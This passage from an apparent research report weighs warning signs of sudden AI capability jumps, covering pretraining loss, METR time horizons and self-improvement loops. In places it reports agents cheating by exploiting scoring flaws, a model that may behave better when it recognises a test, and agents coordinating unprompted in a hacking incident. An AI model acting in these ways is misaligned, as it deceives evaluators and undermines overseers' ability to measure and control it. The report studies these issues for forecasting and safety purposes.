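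METR published the idea as a research note, with less review than its reports get, and the note presents it as one possible explanation. It could be tested by scoring old and new models on the same tasks without letting them reason in writing. If the idea is right, the 2026 break should reappear. There is already some evidence for it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan acknowledged OpenAI had found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell.

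### The 2024 break, which loss missed

The 2024 acceleration was the reverse case. These are OpenAI's loss figures for five models alongside the models' scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, as published by Kaplan and reported by 机器之心. The probabilities are calculated assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of correct token | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
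| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 are the clearest test of loss as a warning sign. They came out eleven months apart, and their index scores differ by 22 points, but their losses differ by only 0.002, about a month's progress even at OpenAI's old pace. Someone watching only the loss would have seen almost no change. The scores come from Anthropic, which argues against using loss as a limit, but Epoch AI's own index puts o3 at 147, close to Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

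The gain in capability that accompanies a given fall in loss also varies. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 27 points higher than o3 with a loss 0.141 lower, or 1.9 points for each 0.01, even though post-training must have contributed some of that gain.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study examined the break itself by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a programming test. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a given date, predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing single observations changed the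 curves' ranking.

Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, fitted three of these measures best. This fit can be used only once someone recognises that a new kind of model has arrived, so it is better at describing a break than predicting one. Several smooth curves fitted nearly as well. The data therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it will keep speeding up, and the competing curves diverge further with each year of extrapolation.

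WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line fitting its scores best. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. An acceleration there may not extend to work that is harder to check, and Kapoor and Narayanan would expect it not to.

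In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread still active in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI record by company and found that the 2024 break was OpenAI's. Anthropic's best scores did not accelerate then, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, which carried Anthropic past OpenAI. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration may come from the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made more than a year earlier, and would not need AI research assistants to explain it. If so, a break at one company is a useful early warning that others may speed up when they adopt the same method. This evidence consists of only two breaks so far, one at each company, with few models on either side of each.

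### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published the figures partly to propose "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would agree not to cross until researchers have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. He argues that loss summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them time to stop.

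Kaplan supports publishing loss and coordinating on limits, but sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss, the first being that it misses what reinforcement learning adds. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's summary that loss tends to set a floor under a model's capabilities but no ceiling. A steep fall in loss is therefore a reason for concern, but capabilities may also rise while loss stays flat.

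The second drawback is that developers can game loss. A developer could change how training winds down, or add other objectives to next-token prediction, and end up with a worse loss but an equally good product. This would cost the company almost nothing because customers don't choose a model for its loss, whereas lowering a benchmark score means either selling a worse product or lying about it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Even honest figures need adjusting. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any shared limit. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the adjustment is easy, which is true for token length because one can divide the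 total loss by the number of characters instead.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. He cites automated audits of four Claude models that were post-trained at about the same time. The score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. But the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was in a test, as Kaplan acknowledges, so it may have scored better partly because it behaved better when it recognised the test.

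Only the first drawback counts against loss as a warning sign. The other two arise when developers face a limit and have a reason to avoid it. Kaplan would still use loss as an early-warning tool, alongside a capability index for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI accelerates AI research. He also thinks loss reflects capability far better than total training compute does. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

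Ivanov estimated the size of the first drawback. He predicted the ECI scores of his 19 open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their release dates and the loss of their base models, adjusted for token length. Together, these accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (range 35% to 75%) thus came from something other than better pretraining. On these figures, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress, and would probably slow it by less, because developers would shift their effort to whatever the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models.

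### Whether a break survives a change of scale

All of this assumes that a point on the index, or a hundredth in the loss, represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. No known measure of AI capability has that property. Suppose your chance of beating a rival on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%. These are two equal steps on an S-shaped curve, but nothing in mathematics or psychology makes them equal gains in mathematical ability. The model behind the scale sets the spacing of ECI points, as it does for IQ points. Loss has a similar problem, because prediction accuracy may be as loosely related to general ability as reaction time is in people. If the units are arbitrary, an apparent doubling in the pace of progress might result from the choice of scale rather than from faster growth in capability.

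Part of a trend break does survive, and some calculus shows which part. Let y be the score on one scale and g(y) the score on any other smooth scale that ranks models in the same order. The pace on the new scale is

g′(y) × dy/dt,

where g′(y) is how much the new scale stretches the old one at that height. At the moment of a sudden break, y has a single value, so the same stretch multiplies the slope before and the slope after. Their ratio does not change. A sudden sevenfold change in slope is sevenfold on every smooth scale.

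Over long periods, a change of scale can make steady progress look like acceleration. If a score rises steadily from 100 to 140 over four years, rescaling it as y²/100 gives yearly gains of 21, 23, 25 and 27, an acceleration of 29% that exists only on the new scale. Leading models come out months apart, so the data show scores on either side of a break but not the break itself. A smooth curve and a kink can look alike in such data, as they did in Epoch's comparison. But for a change of scale to make a constant pace appear to double, the amount it stretches scores would have to double within the few points that separate the scores on either side of the break.

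A distortion in the ECI at a single score level cannot explain the breaks in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's trends. If the 2024 break came from the ECI exaggerating gains around a certain score, every company's trend should steepen as its models reach that score. OpenAI's trend steepened in 2024, when the best scores were around 130. Anthropic's passed through the same range without steepening and accelerated only in late 2025, when its scores were much higher.

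METR's time horizon also has an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through most of this easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and late 2024. Correcting the scale would make progress in those years look slower, so the acceleration that followed would look larger.

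The ECI and the time horizon could share a distortion, because both rely heavily on programming tasks and developers train for the kinds of work that benchmarks contain. The two breaks of 2024 are therefore less independent than breaks in two separate measures would normally be. WeirdML, with its unusual conditions, was the only measure that might have exposed such a distortion, and it was also the only one without a break.

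The 2026 mismatch between loss and the index is harder to explain by uneven scales. If the index were a smooth function of loss alone, the bend in OpenAI's loss would appear in its models' scores at the same date and in the same proportion, even on uneven scales, but METR found no such break.

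## Does longer unaided work with tools signal a jump?

A model can predict text well and score highly on short questions but still be unable to complete a whole job. METR designed its time horizon to measure the ability to complete one. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

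### What a long task demands

METR's example of a task that takes people several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes another fault. An agent doing this needs a plan so that it tests things in a useful order. It has to choose a suitable tool for each step, such as a search engine, a text editor or a code runner, and remember what it has already tried to decide what to do next. It also has to notice and correct whatever goes wrong.

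Repairing errors matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step of a 100-step job. It finishes the job 13% of the time if every error is fatal, but 82% of the time if it repairs nine errors in ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

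These skills also apply outside debugging, so an agent that gets better at catching its own mistakes should also get better at analysing data and breaking into computer networks, perhaps in the same release. This is the main reason to think that longer unaided work could unlock many uses at once. In Kwa and colleagues' collection, tasks that take people under a minute only test knowledge that a programmer needs. Ten minutes is about the length of the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, and an hour is about the shortest job that somebody might pay for by itself. A steady rise from ten minutes to eight hours therefore takes an agent across a threshold, from helping with steps to delivering whole pieces of work, without a jump in capability.

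### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip.

METR then timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no usable human times, it relies mostly on expert estimates.

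Next, an agent attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, gives the equation as

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task and σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The fit finds h and β for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Groups of similar tasks get less weight per task, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

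In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent works for 27 hours. Repetition does not make a task longer either, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task.

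### From one hour to 27

| METR's estimate published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | best public models, on new and harder tasks | up to 27 hours |

Kwa and colleagues first found that the horizon doubled every seven months. At that rate, it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

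The doubling time did not fall steadily. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The last figure is already shorter than November's 3.6 months (about 110 days). Some of the apparent acceleration also came from a change of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. The time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Changing the tasks can therefore create an apparent break in the trend, and the November figures also draw on new tasks.

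Even so, the change is too large for this to explain all of it. Over half a year, a seven-month doubling time gives 0.86 doublings and a 3.6-month doubling time gives 1.67, about twice as many. This is a trend break but not a jump as defined earlier, which would require three times the usual gain, or a doubling roughly every ten weeks.

Forecasters who expected a jump in the time horizon have so far overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs could produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

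In January 2026, Cotra, a METR researcher, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. After the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). November's estimate of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, though a score on harder tasks may not be comparable with one on the old suite. Her revision shows that a forecaster can move far from the trend because of one noisy measurement.

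By contrast, the faster trend has predicted well. It put the company scientist's 40-hour milestone in December 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 40 hours in late January 2027 and 167 hours, a working month, around September 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031.

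### If failures struck at a constant rate

A 50% chance of success is too low for most uses. To estimate horizons at higher reliability, suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of surviving to the end then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

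Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p gives

t = h × log₂(1/p).

The logarithm is 0.322 for p = 0.8 and 0.0145 for p = 0.99. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would therefore succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 8.7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

METR's 80% horizons are much shorter than this model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives the GPT-5 figures, taken from METR's report. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 follows from the results in METR's research note.

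| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 2 h 27 min | 1 h 16 min |

The fitted curve causes part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR found that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes the curve too shallow, so the 50% horizon comes out too long and the 80% horizon too short. Other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. But the last row of the table still shows a sixfold difference between the two horizons, compared with the threefold difference that a constant failure rate would produce.

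The rest of the gap arises because tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would succeed in all six attempts at even a 90-minute task less than 7% of the time. Its failures therefore depended much more on which task it was given than on chance.

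This limits how much a user can gain by retrying. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. On the tasks where GPT-5 always failed, four more attempts would probably have failed too. A company may get a lot of use from an agent well before its 80% horizon looks impressive, but only if the company knows which jobs the agent can handle.

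The gap also provides some warning. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the newest models resemble GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 2.5 to 5 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon would take about nine to twelve months to reach 27 hours. Once agents begin to succeed at a dangerous task half the time, observers could therefore expect most of a year to pass before agents succeed 80% of the time, though this warning helps little if a single success is enough to cause harm.

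Nobody can extend this reasoning to a 99% success rate. For Opus 4.6, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while METR's fitted curve implies about 20 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Are the tasks too clean?

Most real work lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or circumstances change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Progress was therefore not confined to tidy tasks, but even the messier tasks in the suite were only moderately messy, so the result does not settle whether agents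 can handle much messier jobs.

METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the contractors' times matched the agents' performance better. A 27-hour horizon might therefore correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. METR acknowledges this and advises readers to picture the human being timed as a new employee or freelancer.

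Work that needs judgement is a harder test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Even so, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

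Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results support Kapoor and colleagues' expectation that open-ended work will lag behind work a computer can check. The time horizon could therefore keep doubling for some time without the broad jump in usefulness one might expect from its headline figure.

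### How wide the error bars are

METR has very few long tasks. The January suite had 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. METR estimates in a research note that an expert's guess falls within a factor of four of a task's true length about 80% of the time. The longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, because an overestimate can put a task among the longest. A few tasks can also change a model's result substantially. Removing the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

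The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the interval alone does not show how much Opus 4.6 had improved, if at all. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than the interval suggests, because they attempted largely the same tasks and the interval mostly reflects which tasks METR chose. METR has responded to the complaint about sample size by adding tasks, and doubling the number of long ones reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

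The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their level, which makes them fairly useful for spotting a trend break. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the task lengths by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, since the long tasks would then look too short compared with the rest. Testing for that requires data METR has not released.

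An agent can sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program to pass without doing the work. Undetected cheating inflates the agent's horizon and may cause a false alarm. METR looks for cheating with AI reviewers, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then decide how to rescore the suspicious attempts. Counting every detected case as a failure could understate the horizon, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. METR has also rewritten or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating". Such reviews will work less well as models do more without writing out their reasoning.

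### When the tests run out

METR published its enlarged suite in late January 2026. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the suite "now nearly saturated". Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and no task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

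Beyond that point, the horizon could not reliably show a jump. Under a constant failure rate, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at an eight-hour task 87% of the time, and one with a 400-hour horizon 99% of the time. A tenfold gain in horizon would therefore raise the success rate on the available tasks by only 12 percentage points, and a few faulty tasks or undetected cheats could hide that rise.

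Better results can lower the estimated time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the perfect short-task results made the fitted curve steeper. Opus 4.6 had so few failures on long tasks that small changes in the short-task results strongly affect where the curve crosses 50%.

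Between May and the November update, METR had no task suite that could reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have more than tripled in that period. By November, it would therefore have been hard to distinguish a sudden rise in June or July from steady growth, even without counting the time an assessment takes.

Replacing the tests takes more human work as models improve. Fithian notes that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. Timing four people on a 30-hour task takes 120 hours, so 21 such tasks would take as many hours as all the human timing in the original study. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the tasks needed to measure it become about ten times longer each year. Evaluators can estimate task lengths instead, but then the scale no longer rests on the timed human work that made it meaningful.

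Other tests are also becoming too easy to measure new models precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test suite that bars models from writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its developers had predicted that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra nearly exhausted the suite, so its estimated horizon ranges from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end beat the forecast, but the test could not show by how much. A test that runs out early is a sign that progress has been faster than its designers expected, but it doesn't indicate whether the next model will bring a jump.

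### Many agents on one project

Cotra doubts that the time horizon is still meaningful for tasks that take several weeks or more. People cannot usefully split up an hour of debugging one failed test, because each action depends on the one before. They can divide a month-long project, and they nearly always divide work that would take one person years. Very large projects may therefore consist mostly of tasks that take a few weeks at most.

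If so, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of almost any size. Some would divide up the work, others would carry out the pieces, and written records would replace one agent's memory of the whole. The range of projects AI can complete would then expand suddenly, without a jump in any single agent's horizon. If the horizon at 50% success doubles every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it will reach 80 hours around May 2027. The horizon at 80% success, which is closer to "consistently", would reach 80 hours in the first half of 2028 if the gap between the two horizons stays the same.

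Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they can do much more planning and record-keeping than a human team. By March 2026 agents had already written a C compiler and adapted a large game to run on a different system, work that would have taken a person weeks or months. Both jobs had unusually precise specifications, so they are weak evidence about ordinary projects.

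Measuring coordination requires a different scale. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed rating a project by the calendar time that a large human team would need. A project that would take one person a year but a team two months would then count as a two-month task. Evaluators would also need to compare a team of agents with the best result from the same number of agents working separately. Otherwise, they could mistake the benefit of many attempts for teamwork. If the team's advantage began to grow with each model generation, that would be a warning sign that single-agent time horizons could not reveal.

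AI agents can also coordinate without anyone having planned it, as they did in a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. One incident is not enough to show how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common. To find out, evaluators would have to watch groups of agents that have separate assignments and no instruction to cooperate, because a test that assigns agents to a team measures how well they can coordinate, not whether they would do so unprompted.

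## Do self-play and self-improving training loops lead to a jump?

A self-improvement loop repeatedly uses an AI system's output to improve that system or its successor. Self-play is one such loop, in which a system learns by competing against itself or by solving problems it generates. These loops can keep running without new input from people, which makes them look like a warning sign. Whether they lead to a jump depends on how much each round adds compared with the round before.

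### Why self-play worked in Go

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned Go from the rules alone, without any human games. It had one neural network, which took in a position and gave a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. The loop had four steps:

1. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network's first guess.
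2. The program played both sides of the game to the end, recording the moves the search preferred and the winner.
3. Training adjusted the network to predict those moves and that winner.
4. The new network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them.

A better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network better moves to imitate. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. In a second run, a network twice as deep trained for 40 days and beat DeepMind's previous best program, AlphaGo Master, 89–11.

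Self-play suited Go because the rules never change, practice requires only computing time, every game ends with a clear winner, and the opponent is always at the right level. Few tasks outside games have all these features.

The fourth step measured the gain from each round. On the Elo scale, which Go programmers borrowed from chess, a player rated d points above an opponent should win with probability

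P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. Over 400 games, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so DeepMind accepted a new network only if its win rate was at least two standard errors above 50%. Few of the training loops that people have since built for language models check each round as strictly.

AlphaGo Zero also improved on earlier Go programs by less than its fame suggests. DeepMind gave the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol an Elo rating of 3,739, and rated Master, ten months later, at 4,858. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, published nine months after that, reached 5,185. The record therefore rose by 1,119 points and then by only 327. Master had already learned largely by self-play, though it had started from human games. Doing without those games made it much quicker to build a superhuman player from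 nothing, and someone watching AlphaGo Zero's first run would have had a day and a half between random and superhuman play. But the best level of play rose more slowly than before, so someone watching only the record would have seen no jump.

### Problems that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, a language model has no opponent, but its answers can be judged as definitely as a win or loss in a game. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of this kind of training in January 2025. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it had a base model write several answers to each problem, then made the better answers in each group more likely. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

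This loop runs out of useful problems as the model improves. Training compares answers to the same question, so the model learns nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. As more questions become too easy, somebody has to write harder ones. DeepSeek raised the score further, to 79.8%, with a second model, R1, which also learned from worked examples and went through several more training stages.

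In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write the problems too. As the proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and has to work out the third. Python checks the answer, and training improves both roles at once.

The proposer's reward makes the problems harder as the solver improves. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer earns

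reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver attempts each problem eight times, the reward is 0.125 for a problem it gets right seven times, 0.875 for one it gets right once, and zero for one it never gets right. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

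A self-improving training loop raised a 7-billion-parameter programming model's average score across mathematics and programming tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. This transfer makes the loop a more serious warning sign than AlphaGo Zero, whose skill stayed within Go. The average gain also grew with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On problems like those it had practised, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the larger ones kept improving.

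Those three gains come from three different models that each went through the loop once, so they don't show that gains compound, even though stronger models gained more. Compounding would require a model to gain at least as much from a second pass through the loop as it did from the first.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives its model tools and instructions. Changing the harness is much cheaper than training a model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own harness. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the new system tests its changes instead.

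The system keeps an archive of agents, starting with one simple agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on a programming benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents matters because a change that doesn't help at first may become useful several generations later.

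After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks in Python, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several languages. The gain on SWE-bench averages less than 0.4 percentage points a round. To find out how much came from self-improvement, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. That version did worse, so the improved agents were better at making further improvements.

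The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, stayed the same throughout. Anthropic had already reported 49% on that benchmark in October 2024, using the same model with its own simple agent. The loop started from a deliberately basic agent and reached 50%, about what human engineers had achieved by hand. That may not be the loop's limit, but the result gives no evidence that rewriting the harness would improve an agent far beyond what its model can support.

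The experiment also assumes that agents better at programming tasks are better at improving themselves. Later systems relax that assumption. According to the 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Hyperagents, another successor, also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its improvements, part of which the Darwin Gödel Machine kept fixed.

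AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, applied a similar method to the code that trains models. A person supplies a program and an automatic test of its quality, Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the best results go into a pool from which the system draws examples for later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. The affected code ran 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

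Those two figures imply that the code took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If every later round also saved 1%, it would take 69 rounds to halve the training time, or 17 years at one round a quarter. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said it would take months before they could improve the next AlphaEvolve. Faster training helps Google build the next Gemini, which completes the loop, but this result alone is far too small to cause a jump.

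### Can agents train models?

To improve its successor, a model would have to do more than speed up code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the work that turns a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent was given one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks to improve it on, one H100 chip and ten hours. The agent had to find training data and write the training code itself.

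The base models averaged 7.5% before post-training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agent's gain came from fixing the format of answers. The base models could often produce the right answer but in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% with just a few examples in the prompt. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions. Going much further would probably require reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

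Extra time helped only up to a point. Agents reached 10–12% within an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about five hours. Many agents stopped before using ten hours, even when allowed 20. However, agents beat professional teams on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on calling software functions correctly, against 67% for Google's own version, which also had to be good at many other things.

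Scores have since moved beyond the easy range. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the benchmark and reports 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, measured in the paper's own set-up. The best agent had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official ones in March, and 66% by November. The comparison slightly favours DeepSeek's model, because it had extra instructions and in ten runs trained the small model on a larger one's answers. The rules allow this, but it is a fairly simple way to raise a score.

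Gao and colleagues also tried to teach a model to train models. They turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them, and kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the trained model improved. Training on these sessions raised the PostTrainBench score of an open model with 35 billion parameters from 13.1% to 30.0%. The share of its training attempts that improved on what it already had rose from 25% to 35%.

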